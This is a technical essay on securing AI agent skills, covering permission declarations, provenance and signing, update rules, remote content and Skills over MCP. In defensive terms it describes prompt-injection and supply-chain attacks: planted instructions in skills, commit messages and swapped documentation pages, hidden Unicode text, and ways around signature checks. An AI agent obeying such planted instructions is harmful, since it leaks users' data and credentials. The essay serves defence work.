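None of this is part of the Agent Skills standard. According to Pandey and colleagues, the standard's repository had four open proposals in August 2026 for fields covering credentials, environment access, capabilities or required permissions. The declaration below follows grith's layout and takes from Metere the idea of treating publishing as a separate action.

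```yaml
# Illustrative only: no current standard defines this syntax
requested-permissions:
  process:
    spawn:
      - 'git describe --tags --abbrev=0'
      - 'git log *'
      - 'python3 ${skill}/scripts/publish.py'
  filesystem:
    read:
      - '${workspace}/.git/**'
      - '${workspace}/CHANGELOG.md'
      - '${skill}/**'
    write:
      - '${workspace}/CHANGELOG.md'
  network:
    connect:
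      - 'api.example.com:443'
  secrets:
    use:
      - name: 'RELEASE_API_TOKEN'
        only-for: 'api.example.com:443'
  publish:
    - to: 'api.example.com'
      reversible: false
```

- `git describe` finds the last tag. The skill's instructions mention only `git log`, so a publisher could easily forget this line.
- `git log *` allows any options, because the publisher cannot know a project's tag names in advance. One of those options, `--output`, writes to a file. The line is therefore safe only if the limit on writing also applies to git.
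- The Python line names one script instead of the whole language. It still covers everything that script does, so the file and network lines have to contain it.
- The skill needs `.git` because git stores the history there, and the old CHANGELOG.md because the new entry goes on top of it. `${skill}/**` covers the skill's own instructions and script.
- The only writable file is CHANGELOG.md. Leaving out `.git` stops the skill from creating commits or planting a git hook.
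- The network line names one host and the usual port for encrypted web traffic. It also blocks `git push` to any other server.
- The token line lets the operator give the skill one credential and withhold the rest. `only-for` is an addition to grith's format, and a runtime that enforced it would refuse to send the token anywhere else.
- The connection alone would look the same if the script only downloaded a template. `publish` records that other people will see the result. As with labels on MCP tools, the runtime should accept only the cautious value, `reversible: false`, on the publisher's word.

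The list leaves out the system files that git and Python need to start. A runtime has to supply these files to every program, as grith's product does.

Reading `.git` is the broadest request in the declaration because the folder holds every committed version of every file, including any password that someone committed by mistake and later deleted. Leaving the source folders off the list therefore protects only uncommitted work. The permissions also apply to the whole skill, so publish.py, which needs only the new changelog entry, can read the entire history and send it to the permitted host. A better format would attach permissions to each program and let only git read `.git`.

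### What a declaration captures badly

A skill affects the model before it causes any action. SkillGuard has a permission for loading text into the model's context, but every skill does that, and the permission does not describe what the text will lead the model to do. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, a planted instruction told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document. This required the same permissions as ordinary editing, so SkillGuard could not detect it.

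ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a list of 19 methods of attack, warns that agents copy the code examples in a skill's documentation. An insecure example can therefore end up in a project without any unusual request for access. A publisher can hide instructions from human readers, too, in HTML comments or in Unicode characters that only the model can read. A declaration cannot replace a reviewer who reads the text, preferably with a tool that reveals hidden characters.

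Commands that run while a skill loads are easier to declare. In Claude Code they follow a fixed notation, such as `` !`git diff HEAD` `` in Anthropic's tutorial, so an installer can find and list them. The formats above have no field for when a command runs. An entry for `git diff` is the same whether the model chose the command during a task or it ran before the model had read anything. Hooks need this field even more. Some of those on ramimac.me's list send data to an outside server each time the agent uses any tool, so a declaration that applies only while the skill is active would not cover them.

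The usual way around a list of permitted commands is through child processes, which are programs that a permitted program starts. SkillGuard tries to predict what these will do. Once the policy allows a shell command, a small second agent reads the command and any script it refers to in the project, and works out which permissions they need. SkillGuard checks those permissions against the policy and blocks the command if the analysis fails. In the researchers' example, a document-editing skill has a planted step that runs file_backup.py, a script that uploads the document. The manifest has no permission for posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

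This works only if the code is available to read. Commands such as `npx` fetch packages when they run, and a package can run its own installation script. Pandey and colleagues found dependencies in 2,871 listings, of which 2,830 had at least one without a fixed version, so the code that runs may differ from what the agent inspected.

grith instead wants every child process to inherit the limits of its parent, with enforcement by the operating system. The limits then hold whatever the script contains, but a process can also hand work to something that is already running, such as the container service Docker, which starts programs that are not its children. grith's software treats the handover itself as an action to evaluate. A declaration should likewise name any such service that the skill uses.

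Calls to other skills are the least settled case. When Pandey and colleagues ran their listings in a sandbox, the agent invoked another skill in 1,479 of the runs, more often than it used the shell. Most runs had no control for comparison, so some of these calls may have been the test agent's own habit. Suppose the release-notes skill calls a second skill that posts to the team's chat. If the second skill runs on its own permissions, the release-notes skill can reach the chat without declaring that permission. If the runtime requires both skills to hold the permission, the release-notes skill can't do this, but its publisher must know and declare what the second skill needs.

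Skills form too many combinations to review by hand. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) analysed what pairs of skills could do together, using 1,520 skills from ClawHub, which form more than 1.15 million pairs. A skill's declaration can at least name the other skills it is meant to call, which gives the runtime a short list to check.

### Asking for too much and asking for too little

On earlier platforms, developers asked for more access than they needed. Felt and colleagues measured this among Android apps in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), using a tool called Stowaway. Pandey and colleagues report that later studies found the same in browser extensions and Alexa skills. Developers have an incentive to ask for too much because, on a platform that enforces permissions, a missing permission breaks the app, while an unnecessary one causes them few problems.

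For agent skills, Pandey and colleagues found mostly the opposite. They scanned 6,309 listings on SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026 and compared each listing's `allowed-tools` field with what a model inferred from its folder. Of the 6,061 listings with readable frontmatter, only 770 (12.7%) used the field.

| Declaration compared with the folder | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
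| Matches | 166 | 22% |
| Leaves something out | 300 | 39% |
| Lists something unnecessary | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

457 declarations left something out and 304 listed something unnecessary. Publishers tended to omit shell and network access and to list file reading when it wasn't needed. The researchers attribute the reversal to the lack of enforcement.

"Leaving something out" is a slightly unfair description of a pre-approval, however, because a publisher who omits the shell leaves the approval prompt in place, which is often the right choice. The 304 excessive lists are more serious because they remove prompts for actions the skill doesn't need. The scanner may have wrongly flagged some of these lists, since agents open files during most tasks and a model that reads only the skill's folder could easily miss that need. The researchers' own company builds the scanner, and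 nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

If runtimes begin to enforce declarations, publishers will probably request more permissions than they need, as Android developers have. Fewer legitimate tasks succeeded with SkillGuard on one of the three agents tested, and Pan and colleagues suggest missing permissions as a cause. A publisher who gets complaints about failed tasks will be tempted to request every permission.

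Even an honest publisher cannot write one list that is right for every task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, therefore define excess in relation to the user's prompt. For an action a and a prompt p:

```text
excessive(a, p) = sensitive(a) and
                  (not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p))
```

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is unnecessary if the agent can carry out the core steps and reach the user's goal without it. Publishing is therefore appropriate when a developer asks the release-notes skill to announce version 2.0, but unnecessary when the developer only wants a draft.

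Wu and colleagues applied the definition by generating tasks for each skill and replaying them with the suspicious action removed. They confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, nearly 10%. The count depends on the tasks they generated, and it covers what skills do, since most declare nothing. A fixed declaration has to cover the largest task a skill can perform, which makes it too broad for smaller tasks. Publishers could reduce the excess by dividing the list of permissions. The release-notes skill would always request git and the changelog, but would request the network, the token and publishing only when the user asks to publish.

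Tests could also help publishers trim a declaration. grith suggests that publishers record what a skill does in its tests and stop a release if the skill does anything its manifest doesn't declare. The same record would show which permissions the tests never used, but a publisher should be cautious about deleting them. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half of their listings could run shell commands, but saw only about one in twelve do so in the sandbox, because a single run exercises few of the paths through a skill.

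## Provenance: who published a skill and who checked it

Provenance is the evidence that connects a skill's files to their publisher, source, version and any reviewers. Permission declarations depend on it because they describe particular files. If someone replaces publish.py after the publisher writes the declaration, the runtime will check the operator's policy against one written for different files.

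### The parts of a provenance record

For the release-notes skill, a full record could look like this:

```yaml
# Illustrative only, with shortened hashes
publisher: example-org
source:
  repository: https://github.com/example-org/release-notes
  commit: 4b1f07c...
version: 1.2.0
files:
  SKILL.md: sha256:9c04e1...
  scripts/publish.py: sha256:e27a5d...
signature: release-notes.sig
reviews:
  - reviewer: security-team.example
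    covers: sha256:71b3f8...   # hash of the file list above
    date: 2026-10-12
    statement: Read both files; network use matches the declaration
```

The publisher, source and version are only text until someone signs them. With a valid signature, the parts support these conclusions:

| Part | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Which account or key stands behind the release | Who controls that account today, and whether they are honest |
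| Source location | Where the publisher claims the files came from | Whether the installed files match that source |
| Version | Which release the publisher meant | Whether another folder with the same number holds the same files |
| Hash of the whole directory | That two folders contain the same bytes | Who wrote them and what they do |
| Signature | That someone with the private key signed these hashes | Whether that person checked the files or stole the key |
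| Reviewer's statement | That a named reviewer vouched for these exact files | How thorough the review was |

A signature identifies a key, which is just a long number, so PyPA, the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, ties each key to a readable name called the signing identity. For a Python package, this can be the address of the automated workflow that builds and publishes it from a GitHub repository. Verification then shows that the expected repository released the package, but an attacker can obtain an equally valid identity for a repository with a similar name.

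The source location is easier to check for skills than for most software. Skills usually consist of text and scripts that don't need compiling, so a reviewer can compare the installed folder with the named commit file by file.

Registries can record hashes without help from publishers. Google Cloud's skill registry, described in *REST Resource*, stores a SHA-256 hash of the whole zip file for each revision of a skill. Because any edit changes the hash completely, comparing hashes cannot show that one skill is a clone of another with one added instruction. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes a fingerprint that stays similar when someone rewords or renames parts of a skill, and that shows which part changed. The paper does not yet validate the fingerprint's scores on held-out skills, and it treats the safety of a copy as a separate question.

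A reviewer's signature on a skill's files does not show whether the reviewer read publish.py or only checked the licence. SLSA, a project that defines security levels for building software, describes an alternative in *Software attestations*. An attestation is a signed statement about particular files, so it can include what the reviewer did. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could use a skill's files to produce a profile of its capabilities, including the evidence and remaining uncertainty, and bind that profile to the version inspected. They have not built such a system.

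### Signing and verifying, step by step

1. The publisher settles the exact contents of the folder. Leftovers such as the `.git` folder have to go first, and a tool that later converts line endings will break the signature.
2. A program hashes every file and writes a list of paths and hashes.
3. The publisher signs the list with a private key. The signature usually goes into a separate file, called a detached signature, so the skill's own files stay as they were.
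4. The operator's runtime looks up the signer in the operator's list of trusted signers and takes the public key from there.
5. The runtime checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. It refuses to load the skill if a file has changed, disappeared or been added.

The fourth step matters most. If the runtime used a public key that came with the skill, an attacker could alter publish.py and still make every calculation succeed by signing the altered folder with a new key and including that key in the package.

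In Metere's design, the runtime performs these checks at startup, before it reads any outside input, and a failure at any point stops the skill from loading. Skill descriptions reach the model at startup, so a check at activation would come too late to stop an altered description. Metere's list of signers also limits what each signer may vouch for. For example, an operator could accept example-org's signature on the release-notes skill but not its claim to have tested the skill.

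Publishers can sign a skill without keeping a long-lived key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The publisher logs in through a service such as GitHub, Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, and a public log records the signing. The operator's list then contains identities instead of keys. A publisher who watches the log can also notice a release that nobody on the team made.

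A signature on SKILL.md alone would leave the scripts unprotected. Step 3 of the release-notes instructions tells the agent to run scripts/publish.py. An attacker can edit that script to upload the developer's passwords. Because SKILL.md hasn't changed, its hash and signature remain valid.

Zeph (2026), an open-source agent runtime, stored a hash for each installed skill in version 0.19.0 of its skills library, but the hash covered only SKILL.md and not the skill's scripts. Zeph 0.21.2 checks the stored hash every time the agent invokes a skill and aborts if it does not match. Checking more often still doesn't detect changes to scripts unless the hash covers them.

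Signing every file separately would protect publish.py but not its combination with the other files. An attacker could pair the current SKILL.md with an old publish.py that has a known flaw, and both signatures would still be valid. Red Hat points out the same problem for machine-learning models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this by putting one signature over the complete list of files and hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation designed OMS for machine-learning models, but it works for any folder.

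### NVIDIA's pipeline

The chip maker NVIDIA uses OMS for the skills that teach agents to work with its software. NVIDIA calls a skill "verified" once it has catalogued, scanned, evaluated, signed and documented it. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* assigns a question to each check:

| Question | Evidence | Can it stop publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the skill safe to run? | Security scan report | Yes, if the scan finds a serious problem |
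| Does the catalogue already have it? | Report on overlap with other skills | No, it is advisory |
| Does it improve the agent's work? | BENCHMARK.md, with results from live tests | Yes, through the verdict |
| What does it do, and who owns it? | Skill card | Yes, if the card is missing |
| Are these the files that someone reviewed? | Detached signature, skill.oms.sig | Yes, if the signature is missing |

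The scanner, SkillSpector, checks for familiar software problems such as vulnerable dependencies and access to credentials. It also checks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour, so it might flag publish.py if the script uploaded the whole repository. A clean report means only that the scanner found none of the signs it checks for, which doesn't fully answer the question in the table.

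The duplicate check compares the meaning of a new skill with the meanings of those already in the catalogue. NVIDIA uses it to avoid publishing the same capability under two names. In an open registry, the same comparison could help find clones like those on skills.sh.

In the live evaluation, an agent attempts each task twice in a sandbox, once with the skill and once without, using the same model, prompt and grading. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* calls for authors to include tasks for which the agent should not use the skill. For the release-notes skill, one such task could be a question about an old commit, which the agent should answer without publishing anything.

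NVIDIA published results for more than 300 skills from a snapshot of 12 August 2026. On average, the skills raised the score for correct answers from 46 to 87 out of 100, and the score for reaching the user's goal from 39 to 78. These gains in usefulness were on specialised tasks that concern NVIDIA's own products. The security score was already 97 without the skills and rose to 98 with them, so the results are not evidence that the skills are safe. For 85% of the skills, the agents made only one attempt per task, and NVIDIA reported no confidence intervals.

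In its description of the pipeline, NVIDIA says a skill that does not improve the agent's performance is not ready for release. But a skill passes the benchmark if at least one supported agent reaches the required level on every dimension tested. NVIDIA treats the measured change in performance as supporting information that does not override this rule, so a skill could pass on tasks that the agent already did well without it. A reviewer therefore has to look at the difference between the runs with and without the skill, as well as the verdict.

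#### The skill card

A skill card is a short document for people deciding whether to accept a skill. According to NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust*, it names the owner, licence, intended use, dependencies, output and version, describes risks and how to reduce them, and links to the scan report. NVIDIA asks for specific risks. For the release-notes skill, "uses an API" would be too vague. The card should say that the skill sends the new changelog entry to api.example.com and must not send source code.

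The published template for NVIDIA's card is mostly free text under headings, although NVIDIA calls the card a machine-readable trust record. A runtime cannot enforce that text any better than it can enforce the `compatibility` field. The card helps the reviewer but does not replace a permission declaration.

#### What the signature covers

NVIDIA signs last, so the signature covers the skill's card and benchmark report as well as its instructions and scripts. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a user checks a downloaded folder with a command-line program such as `model_signing`, which needs the folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's root certificate.

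By default, this check fails if the folder contains a file that NVIDIA did not sign. The `--ignore-unsigned-files` option turns that protection off. NVIDIA advises against using it for production checks without a documented reason, but the example commands in its announcement and its catalogue's README both include it.

The option matters even if nobody changes a signed file. When Python runs scripts/publish.py, it looks for modules in the scripts folder before the standard library. If publish.py imports the standard `json` module, an attacker can add a file called scripts/json.py that Python will run instead, and the folder will still pass with the option on.

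The certificate file also needs protection. NVIDIA instructs users to download it from the same GitHub repository as the skills, so someone who took over that repository could replace the skills, the signatures and the certificate together. Operators who saved the certificate earlier would notice the change, but new users would not.

A third gap is that the signature covers every file, but the scan required for release does not. According to NVIDIA's *Release Checklist*, the scan skips folders including `evals/`, `results/` and `node_modules/`. It also discards findings in skill-card.md. Some exclusions are understandable, since test material can set off false alarms. But a malicious author could put a script in `results/` and use SKILL.md to instruct the agent to run it. The scan might flag the instruction, but it would not examine the script, and the signature would cover both. An operator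 can close this gap by running SkillSpector separately on the complete folder. Deleting the skipped folders instead would break the signature.

NVIDIA both publishes and reviews these skills, so the signature alone doesn't show that anyone else has checked them. Outsiders can rerun the tests, because each skill comes with its test tasks and SkillEvaluator, the tool that runs them, is open source.

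### Lighter records: packslip and Zeph

In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed a signing protocol for skills, with keyless signing and a public log, as future work. On 5 September, Jeff Dickey, who develops the tool installer mise, announced a format that offers both for skills that come with a command-line tool. As jdx (2026), in *Introducing packslip*, explains, a packslip is a signed manifest that a software maker publishes with each release. It lists the downloads with their hashes, the source commit and any skills for the tool. If the release-notes skill came with a tool, its part of the manifest would look roughly like this:

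```json
{
  "project": "github.com/example-org/notes-tool",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "source": {
    "repo": "https://github.com/example-org/notes-tool",
    "commit": "4b1f07c..."
  },
  "resources": [{
    "kind": "skill",
    "name": "release-notes",
    "repo": "skills/release-notes"
  }]
}
```

The manifest identifies the skill by its folder and git commit. The commit identifier is a hash that depends on every file in the repository, so it also determines the contents of publish.py. When a user installs the tool, mise also downloads the skill, but by default it does not make the skill available to an agent until the user asks.

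mise also remembers who signed earlier releases. Its *packslip backend* compares this with how SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, remembers the machines it has connected to. If a different workflow or key signs the next release, mise refuses it until a person accepts the change.

Someone else can register a repository's name after its owner deletes the repository. To guard against this, mise also stores the repository's permanent ID number, as its *Verification and policy* describes. A renamed repository keeps its ID and continues to work, but mise refuses a new repository under the old name because its ID is different. At the first installation, mise has no record to compare with, so it accepts whoever owns the name at that moment. A team can avoid this on new machines by sharing a file that records the signer and the repository ID.

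packslip keeps reviewers separate from publishers. jdx calls a reviewer a stamper, which could be a scanning service, a registry or a company's security team. A stamper signs a list of the releases it approves. An operator can require approval from at least one chosen stamper, and the publisher's own signature must still be valid. The format does not define what approval means, so the operator has to know whether a stamper read the skill or just ran a scan.

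Zeph keeps a much simpler record on the user's machine. In version 0.19.0, the record contains the skill's name, its source, a trust level and the hash of SKILL.md. The source shows where Zeph found the skill, but not who wrote it. It can be `local`, `hub` (downloaded from a web address) or `file` (copied from a folder). According to Zeph's documentation, `local` includes any skill in a folder the user has configured, so a skill unpacked there from a colleague's zip file gets the same label as one that came with the program.

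| | NVIDIA | packslip with mise | Zeph 0.19.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Certificate from NVIDIA | Repository workflow or key | Not verified |
| Skill files covered | The whole folder | The folder at a named commit | SKILL.md only |
| Review | By NVIDIA itself | Optional, by stampers the operator chooses | None recorded |
| Work for the publisher | Tests, card and signature | One extra step in the release process | None |

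Zeph's approach (last row) is appealing because a runtime can store a hash for any skill, including the many whose publishers will never sign anything. But the hash only shows whether the file has changed since installation, so it can't detect a skill that was already malicious when it was installed.

TYPO3's *ADR-061*, a design decision for a content-management system, lets the operator enter the expected fingerprint of a source's skills, and the software rejects them if the fingerprint differs. This protects the first installation as well as later ones, provided the operator got the fingerprint from someone reliable. But every legitimate update needs a new fingerprint, whereas a trusted key also works for future releases.

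### A valid signature on a harmful skill

The main objection to signing is that a valid signature doesn't show how a skill behaves. Metere compares trusting a signed skill with assuming that a program contains no malware because its code signature is valid. grith accepts that signatures establish who published a skill and exactly which files they signed, but notes that they don't show which credentials the skill may use or where it may send data. The people behind packslip and NVIDIA's pipeline agree that a signature does not make a skill safe.

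A publisher can cause harm through carelessness alone. Suppose example-org's developers add an error report to publish.py that includes all environment variables, so a failed upload sends the user's access tokens to api.example.com. They sign the release with the right key. Every verification step succeeds because the script came from the publisher and no one has altered it. Only a reviewer, a scan or a limit on the script's access to secrets could prevent the leak.

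A compromised publisher is harder to defend against. In two attacks on npm packages in 2026, the malware had valid signatures. In one, on 11 May, attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages. SLSA (2026) explains that they combined a misconfigured workflow in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, with a poisoned cache (stored files that later builds reuse), and took a login token from the build machine's memory. They used the token to sign their packages through Sigstore, which produced attestations that nobody could tell from genuine ones.

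The SLSA project disputes reports that the packages met its third build level, because the build platform lacked the isolation that level requires. This is a fair defence of the standard, though the project has an interest in making it. An operator therefore cannot judge an attestation by its signature alone and also needs to know how well the system that produced it protects its credentials.

In the second attack, on 1 June, someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to several repositories without code review. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, counted at least 32 affected packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. The packages' provenance was accurate because Red Hat's own release system had built them from the repositories listed there.

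Neither case involved agent skills, but skill publishers use the same tools. If attackers took over the workflow that signs a packslip, mise would recognise the signer and accept the release unless another policy blocked it. A required stamper could block the release, but only if the stamper examined the new version instead of approving everything from a familiar publisher.

Unlike a scan, signing can still tie a review to the files the reviewer saw and detect files that changed after the publisher signed them, wherever the change happened. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed model made verification fail. The same check works for a skill that a colleague sends as a zip file, because the folder contains the detached signature.

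Signing also ties each release to a key or identity that the operator can stop trusting. After the attack on skills.sh, users had to find and delete the cloned skills by hand. If a runtime requires signatures from a list of trusted signers, the operator can remove a signer, and the runtime will refuse every skill that relies on that signer's signature. In Metere's design, the runtime locks the list after startup, so the removal takes effect at the next restart. The removal also blocks legitimate releases signed with the same key until the publisher signs them again with a new one.

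## Updates, remote content and withdrawal of trust

Operators rarely need to remove a signer. They far more often receive a new version from a publisher they still trust, and the runtime has to check whether the earlier approval covers it. That depends on whether the runtime recorded approval of the publisher, the skill's name, the version number or the exact files.

### What an approval is attached to

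| Approval attached to | What gets through when the skill changes |
|---|---|
| The publisher, example-org | Every new release and every new skill, including those an attacker publishes from a stolen account |
| The name `release-notes` | Any rewrite of the instructions or scripts, and another owner's skill if the name changes hands |
| Version 1.2.0 | Different files, if someone replaces those under the same number |
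| The exact files, by hash | No change to the folder, but anything the skill downloads while it runs |

TanStack's *Trust model* explains approval by name unusually clearly. TanStack, whose packages attackers compromised in May, makes a tool called Intent that finds skills inside a project's installed npm packages. A setting lists the skills that agents may see. An entry for a package admits every skill in it, including any that the publisher adds later. An entry for a single skill admits only that skill, but it stays valid when the skill's instructions change, and Intent doesn't yet track or report such changes. Running `intent install --review` reopens the list of permitted skills but doesn't check whether their text has changed.

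A developer who allowed `release-notes` in March has also allowed whatever the package supplies under that name in October. TanStack Intent is stricter about skills that come straight from a Git repository, and blocks them all until a future version can pin the exact commit and a hash of the content.

According to *Skills registry threat models* (2026), "version" in most skill formats means whatever the repository's main branch contains when someone downloads it, so a version number may not identify fixed contents. Where a lockfile exists (a file recording what a project installed), it usually stores the name and version but not a hash. Often the registry has already computed a hash for every file, but the client doesn't save them. By contrast, the Go programming language keeps a public log of module hashes that allows only additions, so a client can detect that someone has rewritten a published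 version.

Registries also let publishers rename, merge and transfer skills, so an update may come from a new owner. Some registries reserve a deleted name for a fixed period, such as ninety days, and then release it. An attacker can wait for the release, register the name and publish a new version 1.2.0 to everyone whose lockfile still lists the original 1.2.0.

An operator's record of an approval could avoid these problems by naming the files as well as the release:

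```yaml
# Illustrative only: one entry in an operator's approval record
skill: release-notes
source: https://github.com/example-org/release-notes
commit: 4b1f07c...
files: sha256:71b3f8...      # hash of the reviewed file list
approved: 2026-10-12
expires: 2027-01-12
```

However, when operators pin exact files, every correction to the skill invalidates the approval, including a security fix. They need a way to accept new files without repeating the full review each time.

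### Rules for accepting an update

Many runtimes update skills automatically at the next launch. *Skills registry threat models* warns that they almost always do this without asking the user again, even when a skill's requirements change. For example, the first release of a skill might need no secrets, and a small later release might require the developer's Amazon cloud key. The runtime applies the update because it stored the user's consent under the skill's name.

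Browser extensions offer a better precedent. If an update needs permissions that call for a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. A runtime for skills could do the same by comparing the effective grants of the two versions, where each is E = (R ∩ P) \ D, and asking whenever the new version gains something:

```text
E_new \ E_old ≠ ∅
```

In the earlier example, the operator's policy P would let the release-notes skill write in docs/, but the skill doesn't request that access. If version 1.3.0 requests it, the intersection rule alone would grant it, even though nobody has reviewed the new version. The comparison detects this added access. If version 1.3.0 instead requests `git push`, which P doesn't include, the effective grant stays the same and no question is needed during the update.

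A harmful update can also stay within the skill's old permissions, which already let publish.py send the whole git history to api.example.com. The hash would change, but a runtime that asks the user about every hash change would also ask about corrected typos. A reasonable compromise is to ask the user when permissions widen. Any other change would suspend whatever the skill gained from a review until someone has reviewed the new files. Metere similarly counts test results only for the manifest hash that the operator tested.

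#### Waiting and scanning again

Some package managers now wait 24 to 72 hours before installing a new version. *Skills registry threat models* notes that this is not yet common for skills, so the first people to install a malicious version discover the problem for everyone else. The wait helps only if somebody examines the version in the meantime, and it also delays urgent fixes.

FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* summarises Orca Security's research on a marketplace that scanned skills when publishers created them and again when they reached certain levels of popularity. An attacker could therefore publish a harmless skill, wait for the scan and then change it. Users could update all their skills at once, without reviewing each one or pinning a version. Orca combined these and other weaknesses in three demonstrations, each able to run code on users' machines.

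OpenClaw scans published skills repeatedly. PCQuest reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw packs each skill submitted to ClawHub into a bundle, computes its hash and checks whether VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, already has a verdict on it. If not, VirusTotal scans the whole bundle and examines what the code does. ClawHub then approves the skill, shows it with a warning or blocks the download.

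Repeated scans can catch a threat that the scanner didn't recognise on the first day. They are weaker against instructions aimed at the model, which PCQuest says the system doesn't cover. Rescanning the same bundle also cannot reveal a change to a page that the skill links to.

#### Rollback, expiry and freezing

Suppose release 1.1.0 of the release-notes skill had a flaw that leaked tokens. Its signature would still be valid, so an attacker who can replace the download could serve 1.1.0 in place of 1.2.0. Metere's rollback protection gives each manifest a version number that only rises, and the runtime rejects an older manifest once it has seen a newer one for the same skill.

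A newly installed runtime has no record of past releases, so it can still accept the old release unless the operator gives it a record from another machine. The rule also stops the operator from going back to the previous release when a new one is broken, so the publisher has to reissue the old files under a higher number.

Rollback protection also does not help a machine that never receives the newer version, for example, because an attacker is blocking its updates. An expiry date limits how long such a machine can keep trusting the old version. In the record above, the approval ends after three months even if the runtime receives no further information about the skill. A shorter period limits the exposure further but makes the operator renew approvals more often, and people who renew dozens every week will probably stop reading them.

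Skills can also change while the agent is using them. For example, the release-notes skill reads commit messages, which could contain a planted instruction to add a step to SKILL.md. Metere therefore freezes loaded skills for the session. If the agent tries to edit one, the runtime treats the edit as an irreversible action that needs approval. It also logs the file's hash before and after, whether or not the edit is approved. An edited skill must be verified again before the next session.

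### Content that arrives after the review

Pinning and freezing protect the folder, but a skill can tell the agent to fetch more instructions from elsewhere. AIR, a security company whose product filters the skills and add-ons that companies' agents use, demonstrated this problem in June 2026.

AIR's researchers wrote a skill that promised to build a landing page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill contained no malicious code. It directed the agent to a documentation page for setup instructions, but AIR, not Google, controlled the site. AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace on GitHub and replaced the content behind the link after the skill passed review.

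In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) compared AIR's report, *The Story of Skills*, with the pull request that submitted the skill, the review and the file on GitHub. The file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, after an Instagram advertisement, and that every scanner it tried marked the skill safe. AIR also says that the replacement content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. Hoppe read the file and found no malicious code, which makes the scanner results plausible, but there is no similar support for the figure of 26,000.

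Hoppe thinks that only someone who already knew the address of Google's tool could have noticed the substitution. This seems too pessimistic about marketplaces, since a reviewer can look up a product's official site and compare the addresses. But that check would not help if the link led to a genuine site that someone later took over.

AIR also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. AIR benefits from concern about this, and many of the sources are probably ordinary documentation. Still, whoever controls one of these sources can change what an agent reads without changing the skill.

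A directory hash covers none of this material. The remedy depends on what the skill fetches:

- **Documents.** The publisher can copy the page into the skill's folder, where the hash covers it. The copy will go out of date, but updating it then requires a new release, which someone can review.
- **Packages.** The publisher can list an exact version and hash for each one. This also has to include the packages that those packages install. Registry scanners usually check only the skill's own list of dependencies and do not inspect the packages themselves.
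- **Live replies.** A publisher can't fix these in advance. If publish.py prints the answer from api.example.com, the model reads whatever the server sent, and whoever runs the server can put instructions in it. The runtime has to rely on limiting what the agent may do afterwards.

### Skills over MCP

Anthropic put Skills over MCP into public beta on 24 November 2026. With this feature, the entire skill can be remote, so the release-notes skill could come from api.example.com itself. According to ITmedia, the feature is on by default for Claude's Pro, Max and Ultra plans, while administrators have to enable it on the Team plan. Servers can tailor skills to a user's account or organisation, so two people connected to the same server may receive different instructions.

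The working group behind the extension finished its specification on 13 September. Arcade's *Skills Over MCP explained* describes the draft as it stood shortly before, so details may have changed. In the draft, a server lists each skill with a revision and gives the size and SHA-256 hash of every file, so a client can check that the files it downloads match the server's list.

Checking downloaded files against hashes published by the same server catches damaged or inconsistent downloads, but it does not show that the files match the version someone reviewed. Manufact gives the example of a purchasing skill that consults a separate approval policy. An attacker who takes over the server can rewrite the policy and publish its new hash, and verification still succeeds.

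To pin a skill, the client must keep the hashes from the day of the approval and compare them each time it connects. The draft gives clients what they need for this, and Arcade mentions a client called fast-agent that refuses files with the wrong hash. But clients request a skill by its address, according to the documentation of the development kit mcp-use, so a client should save a copy if it needs to keep using an old version. For skills that servers generate on request, the draft also lets them mark files as dynamic instead of listing hashes. The client then has nothing to pin and should treat each delivery as new content.

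A client's developers decide whether it pins anything. Under its charter, published by Model Context Protocol, the working group can document good practice but cannot require particular behaviour from clients. Unless the client does more than the extension specifies, approving a server means trusting its publisher with every future change.

OpenAI's implementation avoids this, whether or not it was designed to. When a developer submits a plugin, OpenAI fetches the skills from the server and stores a copy, so later changes on the server don't reach users. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to MCP servers, criticises OpenAI for dropping the extension's main attraction. But the stored copy is an advantage for trust, since OpenAI can review the same files that users will get.

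Live updates have one security benefit. A publisher who discovers that publish.py leaks tokens can correct the script once, and every client that follows the server receives the fix. The draft also limits the risk from commands that run while a skill loads by requiring explicit approval for each skill. But a client that remembers this approval by the skill's name would still accept the skill's commands after they changed.

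### Removing a skill and disabling its copies

Removing a malicious skill from the registry is the quickest response and often the only one available, but it doesn't help people who already have the skill.

| Action | New installations | Installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| The registry removes the listing | Stop, unless users install directly from the source | Continue to work |
| The registry marks a version as malicious | Stop, if the installer checks the mark | Stop loading, if the runtime checks it too |
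| The operator stops trusting a signer | Stop on the operator's machines | Stop loading at the next signature check |

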